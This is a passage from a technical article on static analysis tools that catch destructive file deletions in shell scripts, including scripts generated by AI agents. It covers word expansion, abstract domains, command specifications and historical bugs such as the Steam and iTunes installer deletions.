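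A loop can run any number of times, so the engine has to stop somewhere. SaSh simulates three rounds by default, a limit the user can change. If the script lists the items in advance, as in `for f in a b c d e`, the engine goes through all of them. A bug that needs a fourth round can escape, as in this invented script:

```
dir=/srv/app/cache/tmp
for level in "$@"; do dir="${dir%/*}"; done
rm -rf "$dir"/*
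```

`"$@"` stands for all the arguments the user supplies, and each one moves `dir` up a level. With three arguments, `dir` ends up as `/srv`. A fourth leaves it empty, so the last line deletes everything under the root directory.

Shseer also limits loops to a small fixed number of iterations, except for loops that read a script's options through the built-in command `getopts`. It continues those until it has processed every option the script accepts, since the script nearly always lists them.

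A subshell is a copy of the shell that runs part of a script, usually the part inside parentheses or `$( )`. Changes to variables and the current directory are lost when it ends, but changes to files remain. SaSh reproduces this by giving the subshell a copy of the shell's state while keeping its effects on the file system. After `x=1; (x=2; rm notes.txt)`, the variable `x` is still 1 and `notes.txt` is gone. In the Steam updater, the `cd` inside `$( )` likewise doesn't change the directory for the rest of the script.

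When a script calls a function, SaSh interprets the function's code using the arguments it can determine. In `f a $x c`, the first argument is `a`, but the unquoted `$x` may expand to several arguments or none, so SaSh treats everything from the second position on as unknown.

SaSh interprets a called function's code only if all current states have the same definition for it. Otherwise it treats the call as an unknown command, which it assumes has no effect. Portable scripts sometimes use an `if` to define a function such as `clean` differently for Linux and macOS. SaSh would therefore assume that a later call to `clean` has no effect, even if both versions delete files.

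SaSh omits or only approximates some shell features. It handles `eval` only when it can determine the full text of the code, and it treats background commands as if they ran one after another. It ignores `trap`, which registers code to run later, such as when the script exits. Lazarek and colleagues leave it out because a signal can trigger that code at any point. The omission is serious for destructive scripts, because scripts often use `trap` to delete a temporary directory at the end. If the variable in that deletion holds the wrong value, SaSh won't detect the error.

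### Optimistic assumptions

Almost every shell command can fail, and many can fail partway. The command `rm a b c` may delete any combination of the three files, which gives eight possible results. Each additional command multiplies the number of possible results, and most of the failures are uninteresting. SaSh makes three assumptions to limit this growth.

It assumes that a command succeeds or fails as a whole, so `rm a b c` deletes either all three files or none. Shseer is more exact because it treats each deletion as a separate effect, and can therefore represent a command that fails on the first file and still deletes the other two.

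The simplification can hide the loss of data in error handling. Suppose that a script moves photos to a backup disk and clears away the incomplete backup if the move fails:

```
mv photos/* /backup/ || rm -rf /backup/*
```

The operator `||` runs its right-hand command only if the left-hand one fails. If the disk fills up halfway through the move, `mv` has removed half the photos from their old location, and `rm` then deletes the only copies of them. Under SaSh's assumption that a failed `mv` has moved nothing, the `rm` appears harmless.

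SaSh also assumes that commands succeed unless the script tests the result with `if`, `&&` or a similar construct. This assumption removes many alarms. Without it, an engine would have to consider a failed `mkdir` before every line that uses the new directory. SaSh still finds the Steam bug because `&&` tests the result of `cd`, so SaSh considers the case where `cd` fails.

This assumption can also hide bugs that destroy files. The two-line script from earlier, `cd "$WORK"` followed by `rm -rf *`, empties the wrong directory if `cd` fails. Because the script does not test the result of `cd`, SaSh assumes that it worked and has no reason to warn about the deletion. SaSh did catch a failed `cd` before `rm -rf *` in a command from a Claude incident, but that bug lay two branches deep, so the command presumably contained an explicit test. SaSh therefore gives less help to developers who forget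 that a command can fail than to those who consider failure but make a mistake.

Backups have the same problem. The line `cp -r photos /backup; rm -rf photos` deletes the originals even when the copy fails. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` would make it safe, because `rm` would then run only if the copy succeeded. SaSh assumes that the copy succeeds, so it misses the case in which the two versions behave differently.

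Finally, SaSh does not assume a hostile environment. If someone placed the Steam updater in `/home` and ran it as `/home/update.sh`, it would delete every user's files. Lazarek and colleagues ignore such cases so that developers can attribute a warning to the script rather than to the circumstances in which it runs.

An agent working unattended may well encounter a full disk or a missing directory the first time it runs a script. An easy precaution is to require `set -e` or an explicit test after each command that a deletion depends on. The test would stop many of these accidents when the script runs, and it would also make SaSh explore the case where the command fails.

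### The eight classes of misbehaviour

SaSh checks for eight classes of misbehaviour and turns each into assertions. The examples below come from Lazarek and colleagues, except the last.

| Class | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a protected location | `rm -rf "$HOME"` | The home directory disappears. |
| Dangerous splitting | `rm -rf /usr/$1` | If `$1` starts with a space, `/usr/` becomes an argument of its own. |
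| Data loss | `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt` | The second file overwrites the first before anything has read it. |
| Command that must fail | `rm a.txt; cat a.txt` | The script tries to read a file it has just deleted. |
| Mismatched input or output | `VAR=$(mv a b)` | `mv` prints no result, so `VAR` stays empty. |
| Missing command | `command -v foo \|\| foo abc` | The script calls `foo` only after finding that it does not exist. |
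| Misused name | `cd "$UNBOUND"` | No line has given the variable a value. |
| Faulty control flow | `while [ 1 = 1 ]; do date; done` | The loop never ends. |

The class of misused names also covers functions, such as when a script sends output to a file with the same name as one of its functions. SaSh checks names where the script refers to them, and it checks control flow at each condition and loop. It checks the other six classes whenever the script runs a command.

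Only the first three classes directly describe destroying files. The others may just break the script, but they can also lead to a deletion. If `VAR` is empty because `mv` printed nothing, a later `rm -rf "$VAR"/*` deletes everything under the root. Control-flow warnings need the most judgement, since some programs loop endlessly on purpose.

The researchers drew up the eight classes after reviewing the same buggy programs on which they tested SaSh. The classes therefore suit those programs well, but language models may make mistakes that fit none of them.

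In the four-line script that reproduces the August accident, `target` holds the symbol for the home directory when the last line runs `rm -rf "$target"`. This differs from the first example in the table only by one intermediate variable, so under its published rules SaSh should flag the line, which both ShellCheck rules miss. If the model had put the same cleanup in a `trap`, SaSh would have skipped it.

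## Predicting what variables and wildcards turn into

To check an `rm` command, an analyser has to determine which arguments the command will receive. In the Steam updater, these depended on a single variable, but in general they depend on every step of word expansion, which can turn the same word into no arguments, one, or several thousand.

### The seven steps

The shell standard divides word expansion into seven steps. The shell performs the first four together, working through the word from left to right. In the examples below, the home directory is `/home/ana`, the variable `dir` is set to `old files`, and the current directory contains `a.log` and `b.log`.

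| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tilde expansion | `~/old` | `/home/ana/old` |
| 2. Parameter expansion (variables) | `$dir` | `old files`, still one piece of text |
| 3. Command substitution | `$(uname)` | `Linux`, the output of `uname` |
| 4. Arithmetic expansion | `$((6 * 7))` | `42` |
| 5. Field splitting | `old files`, from the unquoted `$dir` | `old` and `files` |
| 6. Pathname expansion (wildcards) | `*.log` | `a.log` and `b.log` |
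| 7. Quote removal | `"my notes"` | `my notes`, as one argument |

Bash expands braces before it performs any other expansion, according to the Bash manual's *Shell Expansions* page. For example, `{a,b}.log` becomes `a.log` and `b.log` whether or not those files exist.

The order in which the shell performs expansions can produce odd results. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) gives the example of `~$usr`, where `usr` holds `root`. The word `~root` would expand to the home directory of the user `root`, but `~$usr` expands only to the text `~root`. The shell handles the tilde before the variable, when the text after the tilde is still `$usr`, which is not a login name.

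Quotation marks inside a variable's value don't stop the shell from splitting the value at spaces, because the shell identifies quoted text before it expands variables. If `dir` holds `"old files"`, including the marks, then `rm $dir` gives `rm` two arguments, `"old` and `files"`. The marks remain in the arguments because the last step of expansion removes only those written in the script.

The number of arguments depends on the value and on the quotation marks around the variable:

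| Value of `x` | Arguments from `$x` | Arguments from `"$x"` |
|---|---|---|
| empty | none | one, which is empty |
| `a.log` | one | one |
| `old files` | two | one |
| `*.log` | one for each matching file | one, the text `*.log` |

If no file matches, the unquoted `*.log` stays as it is and counts as one argument. The quoted `"$@"` is an exception to the last column. Under The Open Group's standard, it becomes one argument for each argument the caller supplied, and none if there were none, despite the quotation marks.

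### Writing the rules down precisely

Greenberg and Blatt turned the standard's prose into Smoosh, a formal definition of the shell that also runs as a working shell. Smoosh treats word expansion as a series of steps between states: start, expand, split, match wildcards, remove quotation marks, and finish with a result or an error. Each rule gives the next state and any change to the shell's own records. Some steps are optional. If `dir` holds `old files`, the shell skips field splitting in the assignment `copy=$dir`, so `copy` receives the whole text.

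Command substitution takes several rules to model. The shell opens a pipe and starts a copy of itself, which runs the embedded command and sends the output into the pipe. The original shell reads all the output, waits for the copy to finish, records the exit status and puts the text into the word. Expansion can therefore have side effects. The line `echo $(rm notes.txt)` deletes a file before `echo` starts, so an analyser must also examine commands inside arguments.

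Greenberg and Blatt compared Smoosh with seven other shells on three test suites, and Smoosh followed the standard most closely on all three. But the standard leaves some behaviour open, and they counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in it. Smoosh has to implement one behaviour where the standard allows several, so a correct prediction for one shell may be wrong for another.

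Smoosh shows that the result of word expansion can be predicted exactly, given the values of variables, the output of embedded commands and the names of the files on disk. An analyser lacks this information before a script runs.

### Keeping a few facts in place of a value

An abstract domain is a small set of facts that an analyser keeps about a value in place of the value itself. For example, an analysis of arithmetic might record only whether each number is even or odd. It could conclude that the sum of two odd numbers is even without having either number's value, but it couldn't distinguish 4 from 6. Abstract interpretation means going through a program with such facts instead of real values.

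An early attempt to do this for the shell came in 2007 from Mazurak and Zdancewic, in *ABASH*. For each piece of text, ABASH records how many arguments it might become, as a set of possibilities drawn from 0, 1 and 2+ (two or more). A variable with an unknown value gets {0, 1, 2+}. Fixed text gets {1}, and so does almost anything in quotation marks. When a script joins two pieces with possible counts *e*₁ and *e*₂, ABASH takes every pair of counts and keeps the larger of each:

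*e*₁ ⊕ *e*₂ = { max(*n*₁, *n*₂) : *n*₁ ∈ *e*₁, *n*₂ ∈ *e*₂ }

For `$1/var/tmp`, the pairs are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2+, 1), so the result is {1, 2+}, which means the word will become one or more arguments.

Word splitting alone does not prove a mistake, because some scripts rely on it. ABASH's rule of thumb is that a word built from several pieces, such as `$1/var/tmp`, should become a single argument, and it warns if the word might become more. It usually does not warn about a bare `$FILES`.

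One script it flagged, from a tool for managing disk images, contains the line `rm -rf $IMAGE/var/tmp`. The variable `IMAGE` includes the first argument the user supplies. If the images are in `/images` and a user supplies `x /etc y` as that argument, `rm` receives `/images/x`, `/etc` and `y/var/tmp`. If the script runs with full permissions, it then deletes the system's configuration.

Mazurak and Zdancewic ran ABASH on 49 scripts from two websites where people shared free software, and found expansion bugs in 20 of them. Thirteen scripts had bugs that depended directly on user input or user-controlled files. ABASH raised false alarms on 11 of the 49. On 60 Ubuntu Linux start-up scripts, it found no real bugs and raised false alarms on 11. These results do not give a detection rate, because nobody counted the bugs ABASH missed, and the researchers excluded scripts that it could not process.

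ABASH ignores wildcards and braces, treats the output of every embedded command as completely unknown, and warns at every use of `eval`. It also has no model of the file system. Seven of the 11 scripts with false alarms in the first group could be shown to be harmless only with knowledge of the file system or of a program's output.

Counting arguments also can't catch some of the worst bugs, which depend on the text a variable expands to. In the Steam updater's `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, the quotation marks keep the variable in one piece, so ABASH's rules assign the word {1} and produce no warning.

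ABASH also warned about arguments that a command might interpret as options. If a script runs `rm "$1" "$2"` and the caller supplies `-rf` and a directory, the command deletes the whole directory. Quoting the variables doesn't prevent this. The usual remedy is to put `--` before them, which marks the end of the options. The warning appeared for 39 of the 49 scripts, too often to be of much use. SaSh avoids these frequent warnings by assuming that an unknown argument is never an option, so it doesn't catch this mistake.

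### The domain that SaSh uses

SaSh keeps some of the text as well as the count. It represents the result of an expansion in one of two ways:

- a known string, such as `/tmp/job`;
- an unknown *x* with a fixed beginning *p*, a fixed ending *s*, and a range [*m*, *n*] for the number of fields, where *n* may be infinite.

A field is a piece of text that becomes one argument. Either its beginning or its ending may be empty. SaSh keeps these facts alongside the path condition, so it can still use the information that *x* is empty on one execution path.

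To build such a description, SaSh first expands the word into a sequence of fixed strings and unknowns. It then cuts the sequence wherever a separator appears in unquoted text that it knows. After `X="my path/"`, for example, the command `rm $X` gives two known strings, `my` and `path/`. What SaSh does with each remaining piece depends on the number of unknowns in it:

| Word | Beginning | Ending | Number of fields |
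|---|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/"job"` | known string `/tmp/job` | | 1 |
| `"/srv/$app/cache"` | `/srv/` | `/cache` | 1 |
| `/srv/$app/cache` | `/srv/` | `/cache` | 1 or more |
| `"/srv/$app/data/$user/cache"` | `/srv/` | `/cache` | 1 |

When there are no unknowns, SaSh joins the strings. When there is one unknown, it adds the text before the unknown to the beginning and the text after it to the ending. When there are several, it replaces everything from the first unknown to the last with a single new unknown, so the `/data/` in the last row is lost.

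The range for the fresh unknown has to cover every way the values might split. If `$a` holds two words and `$b` holds three, `$a$b` normally gives four fields, because the last word of `$a` joins the first word of `$b`. If `$a` ends in a space, `$a$b` gives five.

The other steps are simpler. Lazarek and colleagues treat `~` as the value of `HOME`, though SaSh does not yet support forms such as `~root`. A wildcard becomes a new unknown value with at least one field, and an arithmetic expression becomes one with exactly one field. SaSh ignores any changes that arithmetic makes to variables, as in `$((n += 1))`.

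Field counts can also reveal faults other than deletions. The test `[ $(cat a.txt) = "a b" ]` can never succeed, because the shell splits the unquoted output at spaces, so no single field can equal `a b`. If a script used this test to decide whether to keep a directory, it would always take the branch for a failed test.

### The iTunes updater

In November 2001, Apple released iTunes 2.0, a music player whose installer erased some users' hard drives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disastrous Bug Yields Key Lessons*, this happened only when the installer found an older copy of iTunes. The Mac Observer's *Installer Glitch In iTunes 2 For Mac OS X* reported that Apple withdrew the installer the next morning and released a replacement that afternoon.

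Benson (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?*, reproduces the lines responsible from an earlier message:

```
if [ -e $2Applications/iTunes.app ] ; then
rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app 2> /dev/null
fi
```

The variable `$2` holds the location of the drive, and the rest of the word names the old copy of iTunes. Accounts differ on which drive names caused the damage. A reader's comment in Slashdot's *iTunes 2.0 Installer Deletes Hard Drives* describes a drive named `Disk 1` alongside one named `Disk`, while 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2* stresses names that begin with a space. Field splitting explains both cases. In the table, `/Volumes` is the directory where the Mac attaches additional drives.

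| Value of `$2` | File arguments that `rm` receives | What `rm` can delete |
|---|---|---|
| `/Volumes/Music/` | `/Volumes/Music/Applications/iTunes.app` | the old copy of iTunes |
| `/Volumes/Disk 1/` | `/Volumes/Disk` and `1/Applications/iTunes.app` | the contents of the other drive |
| `/Volumes/ Music/` | `/Volumes/` and `Music/Applications/iTunes.app` | the contents of all the drives attached there |

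Spinellis (2001), in *Risks of the space character in Unix filenames*, traced the fault to the tradition of naming Unix files with short words such as `src` and `doc`, which meant script authors rarely had to think about spaces. He found similar code in a classic textbook and in the scripts of several operating systems.

In the `rm` line, SaSh represents `$2` as an unknown *x*, so it describes the whole word as *x* followed by `Applications/iTunes.app`, with a field range of [1, ∞]. Because *x* is unquoted and nothing limits it to one field, the assertion that `rm` receives no dangerously split argument fails, and SaSh issues a warning. It found this bug in 0.13 seconds. Quoting the word, as in the corrected installer that the Slashdot comment describes, narrows the range to [1, 1] and removes the reason for the warning.

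The domain shows that the line may delete something unintended, but not that it would delete a whole drive, because the drive's location is part of the unknown value. It can be more specific when the fixed ending is a protected location, as in `rm -rf $1/usr`. If `$1` holds `old` followed by a space, `rm` receives `old` and `/usr` as separate arguments, and the second deletes a system directory. Quotation marks prevent this split, but an empty `$1` still turns `"$1/usr"` into `/usr`. SaSh does not warn about this because `$1` could also be `/tmp/job`.

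The test in the installer's first line is missing the same quotation marks. In a current version of Bash, that test would fail with an error when the name splits, so the shell would skip the deletion. The shell that ran the installer in 2001 evidently ran the deletion anyway.

Splitting has also caused problems for agents. One of the buggy programs that Lazarek and colleagues collected is a command from Claude. The agent's shell tool treated line breaks in the command as spaces, so `rm -rf` deleted directories it should have left alone.

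### What the domain leaves out

SaSh's domain has no way to record which characters an unknown contains. This script is harmless with the normal separators:

```
case "$1" in ""|*[!0-9]*) exit 1 ;; esac
rm -rf /var/cache/job$1
```

The first line stops the script unless `$1` consists entirely of digits. The value can't contain a space, so the last word always becomes one argument. SaSh does not record what the `case` test established, and its domain could not express "digits only" anyway. The range stays at [1, ∞], so by its published rules SaSh should warn about a dangerous split. This false alarm is easy to remove by adding a pair of quotation marks.

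Missing information has a worse effect in the other direction. Because SaSh warns about a protected location only when the deletion cannot avoid it, the less SaSh knows about a value, the less often it raises that warning. Here is a script that deletes the home directory whenever `HOME` has its normal value:

```
dir="$HOME/projects"
rm -rf "${dir%/*}"
```

As in the Steam updater, `%/*` removes the last part of the file path, which here leaves the home directory. When SaSh has the full text of a variable, it trims it correctly. For `dir`, it has only an unknown followed by `/projects`, so it again replaces the result with a new unknown, which could be `/tmp/job` or anything else, and gives no warning about the home directory.

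An analyser that started with the machine's actual value of `HOME`, as Shseer can, would have the full text of `dir` and could do the trimming exactly. The script is hard for SaSh only because SaSh analyses it for every user at once.

When `WORK` is unknown, SaSh splits its analysis of `${WORK-/tmp/job}`, which supplies a default value, into two cases, one where `WORK` has a value and one where it is empty and the result is `/tmp/job`. Under the standard, however, this form uses the default only if `WORK` is unset. If `WORK` is set but empty, the result is empty too, and `rm -rf "${WORK-/tmp/job}"/*` deletes everything under the root directory. The form with a colon, `${WORK:-/tmp/job}`, uses the default whether `WORK` is unset or empty. If SaSh works as Lazarek and colleagues describe, it treats the two forms alike and misses this bug.

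The separators can also be unknown. The shell takes them from the variable `IFS`, which a script can change, for example to just a newline so that it can handle file names with spaces. SaSh can still split text if the new value is known. If a script sets `IFS` from an unknown source, as in `IFS="$2"`, even fixed text in a variable might split anywhere. SaSh then issues a warning and replaces the entire expansion with a fresh unknown instead of splitting it. This also loses the fixed beginning and ending, but scripts rarely set `IFS` this way.

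## Describing what commands do to files

Word expansion gives an analyser a command's arguments, or at least a rough description of them, but does not show what the command will do with them. For example, `rm -rf old` and `ls -ld old` have the same form, but the first deletes a directory and the second only prints a line about it.

An analyser uses a command specification, a formal summary of what a command requires and what it does to files when it succeeds or fails. Lazarek and colleagues report that SaSh used command specifications on 44 of their 61 buggy programs, more than any other feature.

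### The specification for recursive deletion

Every SaSh specification has three parts: a usage assertion, which should be true before the command runs, a success postcondition, which becomes true if the command works, and a failure postcondition, which becomes true if it doesn't. For `rm -rf` applied to a file path *p*, the specification is:

*p* ▷ (dir ∨ file<sub>r</sub>) ↠ ⟨ *p* ▷ del, ⊤ ⟩

The sign ▷ means "is in the state", ∨ means "or", the small *r* means that some command has already read the file, and ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true and so adds no information. The whole line means that *p* should be a directory or a file that something has read before `rm -rf` runs, that nothing is left at *p* if the command succeeds, and that nothing changes if it fails.

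The real `rm` deletes files whether or not they have been read. SaSh includes the read mark so that this one assertion can detect two faults. If *p* must already be deleted, the command has nothing to remove. If *p* must be an unread file, the command destroys data that no command has used. SaSh warns only when the assertion cannot hold, so it gives no warning for a file path it has no information about. The check for protected locations is separate and uses the success postcondition, which specifies what the command deletes.

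Other commands, and other options of the same command, have their own specifications:

| Command | Should be true before | True after success | True after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat p` | *p* is a file | *p* is a file that something has read, and there is some output | nothing new |
| `rm p` | *p* is a file that something has read | *p* is gone | nothing new |
| `test a = b` | no requirement | *a* equals *b* | *a* differs from *b* |

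The specification for `test` lets a condition in the script add to the path condition. SaSh does not model file permissions, so for `sudo`, which runs another command with administrator rights, it uses the inner command's specification unchanged.

People wrote these specifications by hand, and small simplifications can affect the warnings. SaSh gives `rm -f` the same specification as plain `rm`. The real `rm -f` reports success when the file is already gone, so a cleanup script can safely run it twice on the same file. Under the published specification, the second call fails its usage assertion, so SaSh should give a false alarm.

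### Two moves onto the same name

SaSh models the file system as a flat table and applies each postcondition to it. Each path the script touches has an entry that records whether it is a file, a directory or deleted, and whether any command has read it. The engine treats a wildcard such as `"$STEAMROOT/"*` as a single entry, however many files it matches.

In the data-loss example from the eight classes of misbehaviour, the second move overwrites the file from the first:

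```
mv a x.txt
mv b x.txt
```

In SaSh, the usage assertion for `mv` requires that if the destination is a file, something has already read it. The table changes as follows:

| Point in the script | `a` | `b` | `x.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| After the first `mv` | deleted | unknown | file, unread |
| After the second `mv` | deleted | deleted | file, unread |

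At the first `mv`, `x.txt` might not exist, so the assertion can hold and SaSh gives no warning. At the second, `x.txt` must be an unread file, so the assertion is false and SaSh reports that the script loses data. The same rule exposes the bug in the cluster script described earlier, where `xargs` runs `mv` repeatedly. SaSh treats `xargs` as a loop and simulates three moves in a row, so it finds the bug at the second move.

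The first move can also destroy data, since it overwrites `x.txt` if the user already has one. SaSh doesn't warn about this because the script is harmless in some environments, which is also why it passes `rm -rf "$1"`. An agent working in a full project directory is more likely to overwrite an existing file this way than a developer testing in an empty one.

The read mark is only a rough sign that data is safe to delete. Adding `cat x.txt` between the two moves removes the warning, although `cat` prints the contents without saving a copy. SaSh may also warn about harmless deletions. Some scripts create an empty lock file to show that they are running and delete it at the end without reading it. SaSh would presumably warn about that deletion unless the specification of the command that creates the file marks it as read.

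### When deleting a directory should delete its contents

A flat table has no link between a directory and the files inside it. Consider this invented script:

```
mv thesis.txt old/thesis.txt
rm -rf old
```

After the first line, the table lists `old/thesis.txt` as an unread file. The second line changes the entry for `old` to deleted but does not change the entry for the thesis. The second line's usage assertion can hold because `old` can be a directory. Under SaSh's published rules, the script passes without a warning even though it deletes the user's thesis.

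In their 2025 paper, Lazarek and colleagues use a similar pair of lines, `rm -r "$1"` followed by `cat "$1/config"`, to explain what a more precise model should detect. The second command must fail because the first deletes the directory containing the file it reads. A year later, they chose the flat table for SaSh because it is simple and a solver can handle it quickly, and they designed SaSh so that another model can replace the table.

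A tree-shaped model includes the missing link. The CoLiS project, which analysed installation scripts for the Linux distribution Debian, represents the file system as a tree in which every branch has a file name. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*. A CoLiS specification relates two trees, one from before the command and one from after it. For a successful `rm /etc/rancid/lg.conf`, it amounts to these statements:

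- The two trees are the same except at `etc`.
- The two `etc` directories are the same except at `rancid`.
- The two `rancid` directories are the same except at `lg.conf`, which is missing from the second.

If a command deletes a whole directory, the second tree lacks the branch leading to that directory and everything below it, so the thesis would disappear from the model just as it does from the disk.

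The tree also lets the analyser follow a path one step at a time, including any `..`. In the toy script from the first section, a string comparison failed to show that `/tmp/../home/ana` was the home directory. With the tree, the analyser starts at the root, enters `tmp`, goes back up, and enters `home` and then `ana`, so it reaches the home directory. CoLiS does not follow links between directories along the way.

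The flat table has other advantages. Its keys can be unknown pieces of text, so SaSh can analyse this script without knowing either argument:

```
if [ "$1" = "$2" ]; then
  mv a "$1"
  mv b "$2"
fi
```

Inside the `if`, the two names are equal under the path condition, so the second `mv` must overwrite the result of the first. CoLiS builds its constraints from the actual file names along a file path, so it needs the text of those names. Its trees also don't record whether a command has read a file.

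### Symbolic execution of Debian's installation scripts

A Debian package can contain up to four scripts, which run before and after the system installs or removes the package's files. The scripts run with full administrator rights, and there is no general way to undo the changes a failed script has made. Becker and colleagues counted 28,814 of these scripts in 12,592 packages, including 9,771 written at least partly by hand.

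The CoLiS project first translated each script into a simpler language, also called CoLiS, with strict rules about where one argument ends and the next begins. It then executed the translated script symbolically to find how the script could change the file system. The project also analysed whole installations, in which Debian's package manager runs several scripts in sequence. Debian's rules allow 39 such sequences, some of them for recovering from errors.

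The analyser also checks idempotency, which means that running a script twice has the same effect as running it once. This matters because an administrator may have to repeat an installation that stopped partway. The analyser computes the relation between the trees before and after one run and compares it with the relation for two runs. The tree model suits this check because it describes a script's total effect on the file system as a formula.

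The preparation script of the package `rancid-cgi` calls `rm` on `/etc/rancid/apache.conf`. The CoLiS specification for `rm` describes how the command can fail, including when the target is a directory. The analyser therefore reported an execution path on which the script stops with an error if `apache.conf` is a directory. This led to a bug report that the script might fail without undoing a change. SaSh, by contrast, would explore a failed `rm` only if the script tested for it.

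The project found more than 150 violations of Debian's rules, and the maintainers had fixed more than half by the time Becker and colleagues published. Some violations involve no dangerous deletion. The paper cites bug reports about an invalid command, a wrong redirection and a script that was not idempotent, among others. One of the more serious reports concerns `ndiswrapper`, whose removal script could fail after deleting some configuration files.

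These results come from scripts that are unusually easy to analyse. Most variables in them have fixed values that the analyser can fill in beforehand, and none of the scripts use recursive functions. Even so, the translator rejected 23% of them, often because they contained wildcards, variables with modifiers such as `%/*`, or advanced redirections. The Steam updater's two dangerous lines contain both a wildcard and a variable with a modifier. A generated script that cleans up a user's project is likely to contain them too, so CoLiS's results on Debian are weak evidence of how many generated scripts it could handle.

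### Commands without a specification

SaSh has only a small library of command specifications. It gives any command that is not in the library an empty specification, which treats the command as requiring nothing and changing nothing. As a result, SaSh does not warn about a destructive command that the library lacks.

For example, `rsync` copies directories, and its `--delete` option removes anything at the destination that the source lacks. The following line is a well-known way to empty a directory:

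```
rsync -a --delete empty/ "$HOME"/
```

If `rsync` is not in the library, SaSh treats an `rsync` command as doing nothing. This mistake also affects the rest of the analysis, because the table still lists files that the command removes.

How well a small library of command specifications works depends on how often scripts use uncommon commands. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of about 666,000 command calls in shell scripts on GitHub, in which the ten most frequent commands account for about 86% of the calls. A few dozen good specifications would therefore cover most lines in scripts like these. But a single destructive line that they don't cover is enough to cause harm, and the study does not show whether language models choose commands in the same proportions as people.

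An analyser can at least report when its analysis is incomplete. *colis language*, the documentation of the CoLiS analyser, describes a separate exit code for runs that found no errors but did not cover every execution, and an option to stop at any command the analyser does not support. A tool that screens generated scripts should do the same, because "no fault found" and "two unsupported commands" call for different decisions.

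### Deriving specifications automatically

Writing specifications by hand is slow because a command's behavior can vary with each combination of options and between Linux and macOS. The Caruca system derives specifications automatically from a command's documentation and from trial runs. Lamprou and colleagues describe four steps, using `rm` as their example.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the command's manual page and writes a description of its syntax: which options exist, which arguments are file paths, numbers or other text, and how many the command accepts. If the description is invalid, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three times. The model plays no part in the later steps.
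2. A generator uses this description to produce valid calls, such as `rm`, `rm -r` and `rm -r -f` with a file path. It pairs them with different starting conditions, in which the path leads to a file, an empty directory, a directory with something in it, or nothing at all. For `rm` this gives 8,749,056 combinations.
3. Caruca runs each combination in a sandbox, where the command sees the normal file system but its changes go into a separate layer. Caruca compares that layer with the original to find what the command created, changed or removed. It also records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file.
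4. A set of fixed rules turns these records into specifications. If `rm -r -f` exits successfully and leaves nothing at the file path in every trial, that becomes its postcondition.

This division of labour limits the errors a language model can introduce. A model that misreads the manual might omit an option or give an argument the wrong type, but it can't invent an effect, because effects come only from observed runs. These runs also correct the simplification in SaSh's handwritten specification. In Caruca's specification, `rm -r -f` succeeds whether its target is a file, a directory or missing.

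By default, Caruca combines at most four options at a time, because trying every set would produce too many combinations. In the GitHub study, about 94% of command calls had at most one option, and only nine calls had five or more.

#### How accurate the results are

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's output with handwritten specifications for 60 commands and found it correct for 59. The exception was `git`, which needs a working repository to do anything useful, and Caruca's starting conditions do not include one. They also checked the language model's syntax descriptions for a wider set of 120 commands. The descriptions were perfect for 116 commands, and 99.7% of individual options and arguments were correct. One mistake was omitting three options of `sort`.

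The figure of 59 out of 60 is less relevant to deletions than it appears, because 69 of the 93 handwritten specifications and checks in the comparison came from two systems that make scripts run faster. Those 69 describe properties such as whether a command can process parts of a file in parallel. Only 24 came from the bug finders ShellCheck and Shseer, though Caruca reproduced all of them.

Caruca reproduced six of ShellCheck's 47 checks for specific commands. It cannot derive the other 41, which concern style, quotation marks or built-in commands. On its own tests, ShellCheck gave the same output with the six derived checks as with the originals. Caruca also produced new checks, including a warning about using `rmdir` on a system directory and checks that commands such as `diff` receive two arguments. The `rmdir` warning adds little protection, because `rmdir` removes only empty directories.

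Caruca's specifications matched all 18 that had been handwritten for Shseer, and Shseer still found the bugs in all 12 of its authors' test scripts with the derived versions. The test shows that Caruca can replace handwritten specifications without losing accuracy, but not that it helps Shseer find more bugs. The larger benefit should come from commands that nobody had described before. Caruca now supplies all of Shseer's specifications.

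#### What Caruca can miss

Lamprou and colleagues estimate that Caruca's trials cover 97.8% of the command calls in the GitHub study. They count two calls as equivalent if they differ only in details such as file names or the text of an argument. Exact matches make up only 10%. Ignoring the text of an argument is reasonable for `echo`, which prints whatever it receives, but not for `xargs`, which runs its arguments as a command. When they ignored differences in text only for commands that print or filter it, the trials covered about 35% of the calls, before allowing for different numbers of arguments.

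Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, and its starting conditions contain no symbolic links. If a tool deletes files only when a certain variable has a value, the trials may never trigger the deletion, and the specification will describe the tool as harmless.

With up to four options at a time, Caruca finished 80 of the 120 commands within an hour, but 24 were projected to take more than a day. With up to two options, it could cover every command within a day except `convert`, an image converter with a huge number of options that hardly change what it does to files.

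An agent's user cannot wait a day for a script to start, but Caruca can also derive a specification for a single call, with some options and arguments fixed in advance. This would suit a generated script that contains one unfamiliar command. Caruca still has to run the command, in a sandbox that protects local files. Lamprou and colleagues describe isolating mounted disks, users and processes, but do not mention the network. A trial of a tool that deletes files from cloud storage could therefore delete real files unless someone cuts off its network access first.

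### Types for the data between commands

These specifications describe files, but commands also pass data directly to one another. In a pipeline, `|` sends the output of one command to the next, and the final output may determine what a script deletes. SaSh usually treats such output as unknown text. In a 2025 paper at HotOS, an operating systems workshop, Lazarek and colleagues propose assigning types to this output.

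Their example is another attempt to repair the Steam updater. This version tries to delete only a subdirectory, whose name depends on the Linux distribution:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/
case $(lsb_release -a | grep '^desc' | cut -f 2) in
  Debian) SUFFIX=".config/steam" ;;
  *Linux) SUFFIX=".steam" ;;
esac
rm -fr $STEAMROOT$SUFFIX
```

The command `lsb_release -a` prints facts about the system, one per line, each starting with a label, a colon and a tab. `grep '^desc'` is meant to keep the line labelled `Description`, and `cut -f 2` is meant to take the text after the tab. But `grep` is case-sensitive, so `^desc` matches nothing. The pipeline produces no output, `SUFFIX` stays empty, and the script deletes all of `/opt/steam/` instead of only a folder inside it. If `cd` also fails, the target is the root directory.

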